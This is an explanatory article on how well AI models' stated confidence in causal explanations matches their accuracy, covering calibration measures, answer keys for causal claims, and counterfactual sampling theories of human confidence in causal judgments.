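# Calibration of AI systems' stated confidence in causal explanations

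## What does it mean for confidence in a causal explanation to match its accuracy?

People ask large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, about the causes of things, such as why a website went down or whether a pollutant causes a disease. An assistant's stated confidence is the number or phrase it uses to say how sure it is of an answer. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a well-calibrated assistant gives a thousand answers with 80% confidence, about 800 of them are right. The idea is much older than language models. Glenn Brier proposed one of the standard measures in 1950 for checking weather forecasts.

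Most calibration research on language models uses questions with a short, known answer, such as trivia and exam questions. There is less work on causal explanations, largely because it is harder to say what the right answer is. Developers publish little about calibration even on ordinary questions. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The reports for all nine gave results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figure.

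An online shop runs as a set of small programs called services, and customers start to see errors on the cart page. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, gave the records of such an incident to GPT-6 Luna, a mid-tier OpenAI model. In the cart service's log, lines reporting a refused connection to the inventory service had risen from 43 before the incident to 609 during it, and lines reporting a successful stock lookup had fallen from 3,205 to none. The model correctly named inventory as the root cause. The task required a ranked list of suspects but no statement of confidence. Suppose the model had added that it was 90% sure. What would make that 90% a good or bad number?

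A single incident cannot show whether the assistant's 90% confidence was well calibrated. Inventory was the cause, but an assistant that said 60% would have been just as right about that, and if the cause had been something else, a 90% claim would still have allowed for being wrong one time in ten. Calibration can only be judged over many answers. Before anyone can collect those answers, they have to establish what the assistant claimed and what the 90% referred to.

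"Inventory caused this outage" is a singular causal explanation, a claim that one particular event caused another. It relies on the general causal claim that a service which refuses connections makes the services that depend on it fail. That general claim can be true even if something else caused this outage. If an operator asks why the assistant picked inventory and it cites the refused connections in the logs, it is giving a self-explanation, a claim about what led the model to its own answer. The log lines may give an engineer an excellent reason to blame inventory even if they didn't produce the model's answer, which might have been the same without them. Because an assistant can be right about the outage but wrong about how it reached its answer, good calibration on diagnoses does not show that it is well calibrated on self-explanations.

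The 90% is also ambiguous. It could be a causal strength, the degree to which inventory was responsible for the errors, or the probability that inventory caused them at all. The two can easily differ. An engineer can be certain that a slow disk added a little to a delay (high probability, low strength), or think it unlikely that a bad software update was involved but know that it would explain the whole delay if it was (low probability, high strength). People can also be more or less sure of a strength rating. Two engineers may both put the disk's contribution at 20 out of 100, one after measuring it and the other by guessing.

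Shou and Smithson (2015), in *Effects of question formats on causal judgments and model evaluation*, showed 73 American adults the results of invented experiments in which a protein seemed to switch a gene on or off. The participants judged, in turn, how likely it was that the protein caused the change, how strong the relationship was, and how many genes out of 100 would change in a new sample. With each answer, they gave a range that they were 90% confident contained the true value. Although the evidence was the same for all three questions, the wording affected both the average answer and how much people agreed with each other. In the psychology experiment in *How multiple causes combine*, people also answered separate questions about how strong a cause was and how confident they were in that judgment. They were much less certain of the cause's strength while the evidence still confounded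 it with another cause.

Of these numbers, only the probability that C caused E can be checked against an outcome. A study that asks a model how strongly C caused E, then scores the answer as if it were that probability, does not measure calibration.

### Measuring the match

Write $c_i$ for the confidence attached to answer $i$, as a number between 0 and 1, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. There are $N$ answers. Perfect calibration means that

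$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Suppose an assistant explains 20 server failures. It states 90% confidence in ten of the explanations and 60% in the other ten, and six in each group are right. Its mean confidence is 75%, but its accuracy is 60%.

The simplest summary is mean confidence minus accuracy, which Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) call overconfidence in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Across their tests of eleven models on trivia, exam questions, made-up answers and predictions of lifespan, mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. Errors in opposite directions cancel in this measure, so an assistant that is far too confident on hard cases and far too underconfident on easy ones can score zero.

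Expected calibration error, or ECE, stops the cancelling. It sorts answers into groups (bins) of similar confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each, drops the sign, and averages the gaps with larger groups counting for more:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $\mathrm{acc}_b$ is the group's accuracy, and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ is its mean confidence. In the example, the 90% group has a gap of 0.3 and the 60% group has none, so ECE is ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0 = 0.15.

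ECE depends on where the analyst draws the group boundaries, and it runs too high in small samples. An assistant that is right 90% of the time will not get exactly nine right in every set of ten, and because the formula ignores whether a gap is positive or negative, these chance misses add up instead of cancelling. With ten answers at 90% confidence, a perfectly calibrated assistant shows an average gap of about 0.07. The gap of 0.3 in the example is still unlikely to be luck, since such an assistant would get six or fewer right out of ten only about once in 80 tries. Papers also differ in the formula. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues, 2026), a large test of models on causal claims, squares each gap before averaging. This gives 0.045 instead of 0.15 on the 20 explanations, so its figures are not comparable with ordinary ECE.

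The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A correct explanation given at 90% confidence has a squared error of 0.01, and a wrong one has 0.81. At 60%, the squared errors are 0.16 and 0.36. The total for the 20 explanations is 6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81 + 6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36 = 5.7, so the Brier score is 5.7 / 20 = 0.285. A lower score is better.

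A little algebra shows why statisticians like this score. If an assistant states confidence $c$ on a set of answers of which a fraction $a$ are right, its average cost on them is

$$a(1-c)^2 + (1-a)c^2 = (c-a)^2 + a(1-a).$$

The second term does not depend on what the assistant says. The first term reaches its minimum of zero when $c = a$, so the assistant cannot improve its score by overstating or understating its confidence. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

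Suppose the assistant now states 60% confidence in every explanation. Accuracy is still 60%, so ECE drops to 0, and the Brier score improves to 0.24. The assistant is better calibrated by both measures, but its stated confidence doesn't help an engineer find out which eight of the 20 explanations are wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the general point that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy has zero ECE but gives right and wrong answers identical scores.

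What is missing is discrimination, the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name is no help, but *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) puts the idea as a bet. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting as half:

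$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

where $c^{+}$ is the confidence of the right answer and $c^{-}$ that of the wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is coin-flipping. In the example there are 12 right and 8 wrong explanations, which makes 96 pairs. The right one has the higher confidence in 24 pairs and the lower in 24, and the remaining 48 are ties. AUROC is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. So the original assistant, with its two levels of confidence, could not tell right from wrong either.

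Some papers print the formula without the term for ties. On this example, that version would give 0.25, which would seem to show that higher confidence goes with lower accuracy. The omission matters because language models tend to give round numbers, which makes ties more likely. In Michael and colleagues' lifespan task, the six chat models gave rounded figures about 91% of the time.

A third assistant gives the same 12 right and 8 wrong explanations, but it states 90% confidence in each right one and 60% in each wrong one.

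| What the assistant says | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for ten and 60% for ten, six right in each | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.5 |
| 60% every time | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 90% when right, 60% when wrong | 0.30 | 0.15 | 1 |

The last assistant has the worst ECE but is by far the most useful once its user has noticed the pattern. It still states 60% confidence in explanations that are never right, so anyone who took that figure at face value would act on bad diagnoses. Which measure matters more depends on the job. A system that restarts a server automatically whenever confidence passes 80% needs stated confidence to match how often the diagnoses are right. An engineer with time to double-check five diagnoses out of 20 mostly needs the ones most likely to be wrong to have the lowest confidence.

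### Where the confidence figure comes from

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Instruction tuning, which is further training on requests and good replies, then turns the model into an assistant. Developers usually follow this with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. In one common form, the score reflects which replies people prefer.

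Stated confidence is part of the text that comes out of this process. When an assistant writes "90%", the 90 is a few more predicted tokens. Token-probability confidence comes from a different place, the probabilities that the model gives to its possible answers. For a yes/no causal question, Kumar and colleagues compute it from the raw scores $z$ of the two words:

$$c = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}} \quad \text{if the answer is yes.}$$

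The two can disagree about the same answer, and a model can be well calibrated on one and badly on the other.

A model's answer has no single token probability, because the probability depends on the text before the answer. This is a reason for caution about treating token probability as the model's real opinion and the stated figure as a report of it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five small open models on four sets of factual questions. They held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it when measuring its probability. The average token score for identical answers rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the change reversed whether stated confidence or token probability had the lower ECE.

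Agreement-based confidence is the share of answers that agree when a question is repeated, reworded or put to different models. It doesn't use the model's stated confidence or its token probabilities. The scale is coarse: with five prompts and a yes/no question, the majority answer can only score 0.6, 0.8 or 1. It also measures consistency, so a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer will score high. Users of an ordinary chat assistant see only the stated figure, if there is one, and any hedging around it, not the agreement score or the token probabilities.

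Tuning seems to damage calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that models trained only to predict text are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and learning from human preferences worsen their calibration even as accuracy goes up. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) offers a small parallel with causal material. Models labeled sentences from medical abstracts as direct causal, conditional causal, correlational or none of these. Pythia-12B, an untuned model, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.149 in its token-probability confidence, compared with 0.564 for Dolly-12B, which is Pythia with instruction tuning added.

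That result is less damning than it looks, because accuracy was 23% for Pythia and 21% for Dolly on a task where guessing gives 25%. Like the assistant that says 60% every time, Pythia barely varied its confidence. It spread its probability almost evenly over the options and was right about as often as chance. Both are also small, older models, and the test was about reading causal sentences, not about whether the causal claims were true.

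### What counts as the right answer

All the formulas assume $y_i$ is known. Somebody can look it up for a trivia question, but has to decide it for a causal explanation. The answer key may be a published causal graph, a fault the experimenter planted, an expert's finding or the majority view of human judges.

To check general causal claims, researchers mostly use a causal graph, a diagram in which experts have drawn an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly causes. Kumar and colleagues ask a model whether A directly causes B and mark a "yes" correct if the graph has an arrow from A to B. But whether a cause counts as direct depends on which variables the expert chose to include. Their example is a chain that runs from viral exposure to infection to a positive test. A model that says exposure directly causes the positive test is wrong because the influence passes through infection,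 but the same answer would be right if the diagram left out infection. Each of their datasets has a single graph and no record of how much other experts would agree with it, so some of the claims marked false may be true ones that the expert left out.

Another drawback of published graphs is that models may have memorized them. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) found that GPT-4 could complete several popular graphs almost perfectly after seeing only part of each. A model's confidence about a graph it remembers is weak evidence of how confident it would be about a new causal claim. Kumar and colleagues ran this kind of check on 72 model-graph pairs and flagged five, all involving the same seven-variable medical graph.

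For singular explanations, an experimenter can establish the true cause by introducing a fault on purpose. Most of the evidence on server failures depends on this method, but the resulting cases are often unsuitable for testing explanations. When Bi and colleagues screened 542 cases from public collections, they kept only 348. The rejected cases included 56 in which they could find no evidence of the fault in the data, 69 in which the system was already misbehaving or another fault lay close by, 20 with several faults, and 8 with contradictory labels. The people who build these collections know about the problem, and *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) describes introducing each fault several times and having engineers confirm its effects, so that the label records what an expert should see in the data and not merely which command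 was run.

Sometimes the planted cause is one that no real incident could have. *Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents* (2026) points out that in one widely used collection, the official root cause of many failures is the fault-injection tool's own entry in the system, which appears among the evidence.

Wrong labels add noise to a calibration study and also bias it toward finding overconfidence. If an assistant says 90% and is right 90% of the time, but is marked against a key in which one label in ten is wrong, it will score about 81% unless its mistakes happen to coincide with the key's. It will then look overconfident even though it is perfectly calibrated.

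Outside the laboratory, researchers have not set the cause themselves, so the best available answer is often an expert's finding. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification*, used 50 reports of harm to patients who were taking between two and eleven drugs. Three pharmacists rated each drug on a scale from "certain" to "unlikely" as the cause. In a first trial round, they missed their target for agreement, a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement). They discussed their differences, met the target in a second round, and reached 0.75 in the main study. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* reports a similar process, with a kappa of 0.641 after the discussion and 0.762 in the main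 study.

Those figures are respectable evidence that trained people can learn to apply a scale in the same way, but people who do so can still agree on the wrong cause. This design scores a model as wrong whenever it disagrees with the panel, even when the panel is mistaken.

Finally, for questions about blame and responsibility, researchers ask a crowd and treat the majority answer as correct. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, tells the model to give the answer that most people would give. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025) reports that an earlier collection of this kind gives a 100–0 split and a 51–49 split the same label. The average human scores 69.6% against those labels, but this doesn't show that people are bad at the task, because nearly half of them must be marked wrong on a close question.

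When the majority's answer is counted as the correct one, a model can score badly on calibration for accurately reporting how much people disagree. Suppose people split 70–30 on each of a hundred stories, and a model has learned this split exactly. It gives the majority answer every time with 70% confidence. All hundred answers count as correct, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.30, the gap between its accuracy and its confidence. To reach zero, it would have to claim certainty about stories on which 30% of people disagree with the majority. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan et al., 2022) showed this effect with real votes on whether one sentence follows from another. A predictor that copied the human vote shares had perfect accuracy and an ECE of 0.25. An ordinary trained model with 74% accuracy had an ECE of 0.14, so it looked better calibrated.

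Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, found that the standard correction, rescaling a model's confidence to fit the majority labels, can make it match the actual spread of answers less well. In a small artificial problem where one group of items had a true 70–30 split, rescaling lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) against the majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11% but raised the ECE against the actual spread of answers from 6.26% to 9.64%. Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model's probabilities $f_k$ with the human vote shares $\pi_k$ item by item, using the distance $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |f_k - \pi_k|$. This is a sensible measure of whether a model has learned how people's answers divide, but it does not measure whether those people are right about the cause.

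All of these keys mark an explanation as right or wrong, but explanations are often partly right. *Causal Judgment in the Wild* describes an imaginary machine that gives complete explanations. Asked about a forest fire, it would list the lightning, the dead tree, the months of drought, the oxygen in the air and so on without end, while a person would just say "lightning". The short answer is true but leaves out nearly all the causes, and whether it deserves full marks depends on whether the listener wanted to know about the spark or the drought.

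Accuracy in diagnosis also depends on what counts as a correct answer. Where the true fault lay in a host machine, Bi and colleagues found that the models mentioned the right machine in 85–90% of runs but mostly blamed a program running on it. Those answers count as misses, though an engineer reading the full reply might well have found the fault. The drug study's scoring is too generous. In 28 of its 50 cases, the experts named two or more primary suspects, and a model that named any one of them scored a hit. If a model says it is 90% sure of a drug, a doctor would probably take that as a 90% chance that the drug was responsible, but the score only tests whether the drug was among the experts' primary suspects.

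Marking an explanation only as right or wrong also ignores how the assistant reached it, so an ordinary calibration study counts a lucky guess at 90% confidence in the assistant's favour. *DataTrace* (2026), a test in which AI agents trace errors in data systems, scores the diagnosis and the evidence behind it separately. On average, seven commercial models found the root cause 48% of the time and had an 18% rate of answers unsupported by the evidence they had inspected.

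More detailed marking could fix much of this. The confidence question could specify exactly what it covers ("how likely is it that inventory was one of the causes?"), and the key could list every acceptable answer. But no marking scheme helps with ratings of causal strength, because they have no answer key. In *Measuring and Modeling Confidence in Human Causal Judgment*, O'Neill, Henne and colleagues (2021) asked people to what degree a man won a dollar because he drew a green ball, and then how confident they were in that rating. If one person says 0.6 and another says 0.8, nobody can show that either is mistaken. Their confidence may still vary with the details of the story, in ways that a theory of causal judgement may predict, but it cannot be well or badly calibrated because there is no accuracy for it to match.

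## What do counterfactual sampling models predict about confidence?

When people rate how strongly one event caused another, they feel surer of some ratings than others, even though they have no correct answers to check them against. Counterfactual sampling, a theory of how people make these ratings, may explain why. It builds on an old idea in philosophy, that lightning caused a forest fire if the fire would not have happened without it. But by that definition the oxygen in the air also caused the fire, and hardly anyone would call it a cause.

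*Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) traces the difference to what people regard as normal, which covers both what usually happens and what is supposed to happen. In one story, a receptionist runs out of pens after an administrative assistant and a professor each take one. People blame the professor more if the department forbids professors to take pens, even though professors usually take them in both versions of the story. In another story, Alex wins a game only if a coin lands heads and two dice add up to more than a set number. Almost any roll beats 2, but only a double six beats 11. People see the coin flip as less of a cause of the win when Alex needs a double six, although the coin is the same. This difference disappears if either heads or a high enough roll would have been enough to win.

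Sampling theories explain these patterns by proposing that people imagine other ways things could have gone, usually likely or proper ones, and check what difference the cause makes in each. Almost nobody imagines a forest without oxygen, so people rarely notice that a forest fire needs it. Icard and colleagues found that people's ratings follow a formula that this kind of sampling would produce, but they did not test whether people draw samples in their heads.

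### From imagined rounds to a rating

In the experiment by O'Neill and colleagues, Joe drew a ball from each of two boxes without looking and won a dollar. He got a green ball from the left box and a blue ball from the right box. Under one version of the rules he needed both to win, and under the other either was enough. Let C be the focal cause, the one people rate, which here is drawing the green ball. Let A be the alternate cause, drawing the blue ball, and let E be the effect, winning the dollar. Each is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The two draws don't affect each other.

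According to the theory, someone judging the green ball imagines another round of the game, in which green and blue balls turn up with their usual probabilities. They give that round a score for the difference the green ball makes, repeat this for more rounds, and report the average score as their rating. In symbols, with κ for the score of one round,

$$C' \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(P(C)), \qquad A' \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(P(A)), \qquad \kappa = f(C', A').$$

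Bernoulli means a weighted coin flip, and the primes on C′ and A′ distinguish imagined draws from real ones. The theories differ in the function f, which is the scoring rule.

Icard and colleagues' rule, known as necessity-sufficiency, asks one of two questions. If the imagined round contains a green ball, was the green ball sufficient, so that Joe wins? If it doesn't, was the green ball necessary, so that Joe loses without it? A yes scores 1 and a no scores 0. Write $E_1$ for the outcome of the imagined round with the green ball put in, and $E_0$ for the outcome with it taken out. O'Neill and colleagues print the rule as

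$$\kappa_{\mathrm{NS}} = C'E_1 + (1 - C')(1 - E_0).$$

Suppose 30% of the balls in the left box are green and 60% of those in the right box are blue. There are four possible rounds.

| Imagined round | Probability | Score if Joe needs both balls | Score if either ball wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and blue | 0.18 | 1 | 1 |
| Green, no blue | 0.12 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue, no green | 0.42 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.28 | 1 | 1 |
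| Average score | | 0.88 | 0.58 |

If 80% of the balls in the left box are green, the average falls to 0.68 when Joe needs both a green and a blue ball to win, and rises to 0.88 when either one is enough. When he needs both, the green ball is always necessary but is sufficient only if a blue one turns up too. As green balls become more common, more of the imagined rounds test sufficiency, which can fail, so the average falls. When either ball is enough, a green ball is always sufficient, so making green balls more common raises the average.

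Icard and colleagues' formula predicted the second of these effects. When either cause is enough to produce the outcome, an unusual event should seem less of a cause, and their two experiments found this. Most other explanations of why people blame unusual events predict that it should seem more of one.

O'Neill and colleagues compared this rule with four others. Delta P is the plain difference the cause makes, $E_1 - E_0$. Power PC divides that difference by $1 - E_0$, so that a cause is not marked down for rounds in which the effect would have happened anyway. Crediting causality compares the outcome with the green ball put in with the outcome of the round as imagined, $E'$. Counterfactual effect size, which Tadeg Quillien proposed in 2020, multiplies the plain difference by the standard deviation of the cause over that of the effect. The average then equals the correlation between cause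 and effect across the imagined rounds. With $c$ for $P(C)$ and $a$ for $P(A)$, the five rules give these ratings:

| Rule | Score for one round | Average if both are needed | Average if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta P | $E_1 - E_0$ | $a$ | $1 - a$ |
| Power PC | $(E_1 - E_0)/(1 - E_0)$ | $a$ | $1$ |
| Crediting causality | $E_1 - E'$ | $a(1 - c)$ | $(1 - a)(1 - c)$ |
| Necessity-sufficiency | $C'E_1 + (1 - C')(1 - E_0)$ | $1 - c(1 - a)$ | $1 - a(1 - c)$ |
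| Counterfactual effect size | $(E_1 - E_0)\,\sigma_C/\sigma_E$ | $a\,\sigma_C/\sigma_E$ | $(1 - a)\,\sigma_C/\sigma_E$ |

The paper's effect-size formula flips the imagined value of C and divides by $1 - 2C'$, but for a yes/no cause it reduces to the simpler version here. Power PC gives 1 whenever either ball is enough because its score is 1 in every round without a blue ball and undefined (zero divided by zero) in the other rounds.

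The comparison is a little unfair to the older rules, because their inventors did not design them for this use. Delta P dates from the 1960s, and Power PC and crediting causality from 1997. Power PC, for instance, comes from work on general causal claims. Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, stress that the strength of a particular cause in a single case differs from the strength of a general causal relationship. O'Neill and colleagues say they are only testing whether the formulas work for ratings of single events.

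### From spread to confidence

So far the theory uses only the average of the scores. In a 2022 conference paper, O'Neill and colleagues proposed that people also notice how much the scores vary. People should be confident in their rating if the green ball makes a difference in nearly every imagined round, and less sure if it does so in only some. The 2024 journal version, *Modeling confidence in causal judgments*, states the general prediction that people are more confident when the cause's effect varies less across the possibilities they imagine.

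The standard deviation, σ, measures this spread. A score that is always 0 or 1, with average μ, has

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1 - \mu)}.$$

The spread is zero when μ is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when μ is 0.5.

| Rule of the game | Green balls | Predicted rating | Standard deviation | Predicted confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe needs both | 30% | 0.88 | 0.32 | higher |
| Joe needs both | 80% | 0.68 | 0.47 | lower |
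| Either ball wins | 30% | 0.58 | 0.49 | lower |
| Either ball wins | 80% | 0.88 | 0.32 | higher |

The theory doesn't turn a standard deviation of 0.32 into any particular confidence, such as 85%. It only ranks situations.

The other rules predict different patterns of confidence. Under Delta P, the spread of scores depends only on how common blue balls are, so the number of green balls should not affect confidence. Power PC gives the same score every time when either ball is enough, so it predicts that confidence never changes in that game. Confidence can therefore help distinguish rules that predict ratings about equally well.

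The necessity-sufficiency figures depend on a detail of Icard and colleagues' proposal that O'Neill and colleagues changed. To judge whether a cause was necessary, Icard and colleagues hold the other cause at its actual value. Joe drew a blue ball, so the green one was not necessary in the game where either ball wins. Adam Morris and colleagues interpret the proposal the same way in their 2019 paper, *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*. In every imagined round, O'Neill and colleagues' formula instead resamples whether Joe draws a blue ball, so the green ball sometimes counts as necessary.

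When Joe needs both balls, the change makes no difference, because losing the green ball loses the game whatever happens in the right box. When either ball is enough, the rating in Icard and colleagues' original version is $P(C)$. The predicted ratings become 0.30 and 0.80 (standard deviations 0.46 and 0.40) instead of 0.58 and 0.88 (standard deviations 0.49 and 0.32). The original version also implies that confidence in this game should be lowest when half the balls are green and higher when the proportion is above or below half, whereas O'Neill and colleagues' version mostly implies a steady rise as green balls become more common. The experiment's results for "necessity-sufficiency" therefore apply to O'Neill and colleagues' modified formula.

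### The experiment

O'Neill and colleagues recruited 3,020 American adults online and analysed the answers of 2,902, after excluding those who said they had not paid attention. Everyone read six short stories: the casino game, a carnival game with rubber ducks, a birthday party where two people bob for fruit, a bet over who pays for drinks, a draw for household chores, and a party game with two spinning wheels. Three stories ended well for the characters and three ended badly. In all six, both possible causes and the outcome happened.

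For each story, a computer randomly chose whether the outcome needed both causes or only one. It also set the probability of each cause between 10% and 100%, in steps of ten, giving 100 possible combinations for each rule. A picture showed the probabilities, for example as coloured balls in two boxes. On the same screen, participants used one slider to rate to what degree the outcome happened because of the focal cause, and another to rate their confidence in that answer, both from "not at all" to "totally". Each of the 2,902 participants rated six stories, giving about 17,400 pairs of ratings, or roughly 87 for each combination of rule and probabilities.

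The strength ratings mostly matched earlier findings. When the outcome needed both causes, people rated the focal cause lower the more common it was, and higher the more common the alternate cause was. When either cause was enough, both trends reversed. In this second case, Icard and colleagues' original formula makes the rating depend only on $P(C)$, so it cannot account for the fall in ratings as the alternate cause became more common. O'Neill and colleagues' modification therefore fits people's ratings better here.

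To compare the rules, the researchers fitted a smooth surface to the average ratings across each grid and correlated it with each rule's predictions. Counterfactual effect size best predicted strength ratings, with a correlation of 0.88 when the outcome needed both causes and 0.74 when either was enough. All five rules predicted ratings to some extent when the outcome needed both causes. When either was enough, Power PC and crediting causality failed to predict them, with correlations of 0 and −0.04.

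Confidence also changed with the probabilities of the causes. When the outcome needed both causes, people were more confident the rarer the focal cause and the more common the alternate one. When either cause was enough, they grew more confident as the focal cause became more common. Necessity-sufficiency was the only rule that predicted confidence in both situations, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.66. Effect size, the best rule for strength ratings, correlated with confidence at 0.69 when the outcome needed both causes but at −0.42 when either was enough.

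Effect size failed because its score can be larger than 1, so its spread doesn't follow the simple formula above. In the game where either ball wins, with 60% blue balls, going from 30% to 80% green raises the predicted rating from 0.41 to 0.59, as it should. But it also raises the standard deviation from 0.50 to 0.72, which implies less confidence, whereas people became more confident. The correlation of 0.69 when Joe needs both balls overstates how well effect size fits. By the printed formula, the spread in that game shrinks as either colour becomes more common. This matches people's confidence for the blue balls but not the green ones, so the blue balls presumably account for most of the correlation.

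### Does spread explain the confidence?

O'Neill and colleagues regard the result as strong evidence for the necessity-sufficiency rule. Its inventors designed it to explain causal ratings, not confidence, so they couldn't have tuned it to fit the confidence data. This is a fair argument, and most of the other rules did fail. But the evidence that people work out their confidence from the spread of imagined outcomes is weaker than the correlations make it seem.

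Confidence varied little across the grids. It averaged 0.84 on the 0-to-1 scale, with grid averages from about 0.82 to 0.86, while the strength ratings ranged from about 0.60 to 0.75. The researchers warn that many people may have been too close to the top of the scale for differences to show. They also rescaled every rule's predictions to run from 0 to 1, and correlation doesn't depend on the size of changes in any case. The correlation of 0.77 therefore means that confidence rises and falls in roughly the right places, but the probabilities could still have almost no practical effect on how sure people feel. The correlation also uses smoothed group averages, so it can be high even when the theory is poor at predicting any one person's confidence.

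A more serious problem is that, for a yes/no score, the average determines the standard deviation. If necessity-sufficiency predicts a rating of 0.88, the standard deviation must be 0.32. In 85 of the 100 combinations of probabilities in each game, the predicted rating is above one half, where a higher rating always means a smaller standard deviation. The theory's prediction about confidence is therefore mostly that people will be surer of higher ratings.

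People could easily follow that pattern without imagining anything. Someone who pushes the first slider towards "totally" may push the second one the same way, because a strong answer feels like a sure one. In the data, confidence did rise and fall largely where the strength ratings did. The researchers repeated their analysis with three other measures of spread and got similar results, but this doesn't help. One of the three, the coefficient of variation, divides the standard deviation by the average. For a yes/no score that gives

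$$\frac{\sigma}{\mu} = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \mu}{\mu}},$$

which always falls as μ rises. On this measure the theory says exactly that higher ratings come with more confidence, and it fits about as well as the version based on the standard deviation.

Earlier work suggested that ratings and confidence are connected. *Confidence and gradation in causal judgment* (2022), from the same group, reanalyzed four studies and found that most people use a sliding scale as if it offered only a few choices. They mostly treat an event as a cause or not a cause, with some ratings in between. The group then tested competing explanations for the in-between ratings, including the possibility that people give them when they are unsure. The statistical analysis in the later experiment allows for correlations, described as already known, between confidence, average ratings and how much ratings vary.

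An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the average contribution the same and changing the spread. One machine could always add 50 cents to a one-dollar prize, while another adds the whole dollar half the time and nothing the other half. Both contribute 50 cents on average, but only the second varies. If people base their confidence on the spread, they should be surer of their ratings for the first machine. If they are simply surer of higher ratings, they should be equally confident about both machines.

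It is also unclear why the spread should make anyone less sure. The participants knew the rules, the probabilities and what had happened, so they could work out the average score exactly, however much the individual scores varied, just as someone can be certain that a fair coin lands heads half the time. The spread would matter to someone who estimated the average from a few imagined rounds. The typical error of an average from $K$ rounds is $\sigma/\sqrt{K}$, so with ten rounds it is about 0.10 for a standard deviation of 0.32 and 0.15 for one of 0.47. But then confidence should also rise with the number of rounds imagined, so a person who thinks for longer should become surer, which the experiment did not test.

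Outside the laboratory, people usually have other doubts about causes. An engineer looking at a failed server may not know which services depend on which, or whether the logs are complete. The participants had no such doubts, and O'Neill and colleagues suggest this is why their confidence was so high. *How multiple causes combine*, in which people had to learn about causes from data, hints at what might happen when people do have such doubts. As it became clear that two causes were interacting, people grew less certain about how strong a cause was, while a Bayesian model, which updates its estimates by the rules of probability, implied that they should grow more certain.

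The theory predicts how sure people feel about their ratings of causal strength, not whether their confidence is well calibrated. If Joe needed both balls to win, drawing a green one helped him whether the box held 30% green balls or 80%, so confidence that it helped should be close to 100% in both cases. The theory still predicts that people will feel less sure of their strength rating in one case than in the other. A language model given the same stories could reproduce this pattern perfectly and still be badly calibrated about what causes what.

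O'Neill and colleagues propose a first-order account, in which the rating and the confidence both come from the same imagined outcomes. They also mention two alternatives. In a second-order account, a separate process judges how reliable the rating is, perhaps using information that played no part in it. Or people may rely on a rule of thumb, such as feeling surer about stronger answers. In the short theoretical paper *Metacognition as modal cognition*, O'Neill, Lagnado and Fleming (2025) extend the second-order account. They suggest that people judge their own thinking by imagining alternatives to it, for example by considering whether they would have reached the same answer in a slightly different situation.

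### Newer sampling models

Newer work supports the idea that imagined possibilities shape causal ratings, though it doesn't favour necessity-sufficiency over effect size. *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention* (O'Neill, Henne and colleagues, 2025) uses a story in which Mike knocks a bottle in a bar, Jack is about to catch it, and Peter pushes Jack out of the way, so the bottle falls and spills. People usually see Mike as more of a cause than Peter. This preference was stronger when Jack was slow and unlikely to make the catch (average ratings of 0.80 for Mike and 0.53 for Peter) than when he was a skilled juggler (0.69 and 0.60).

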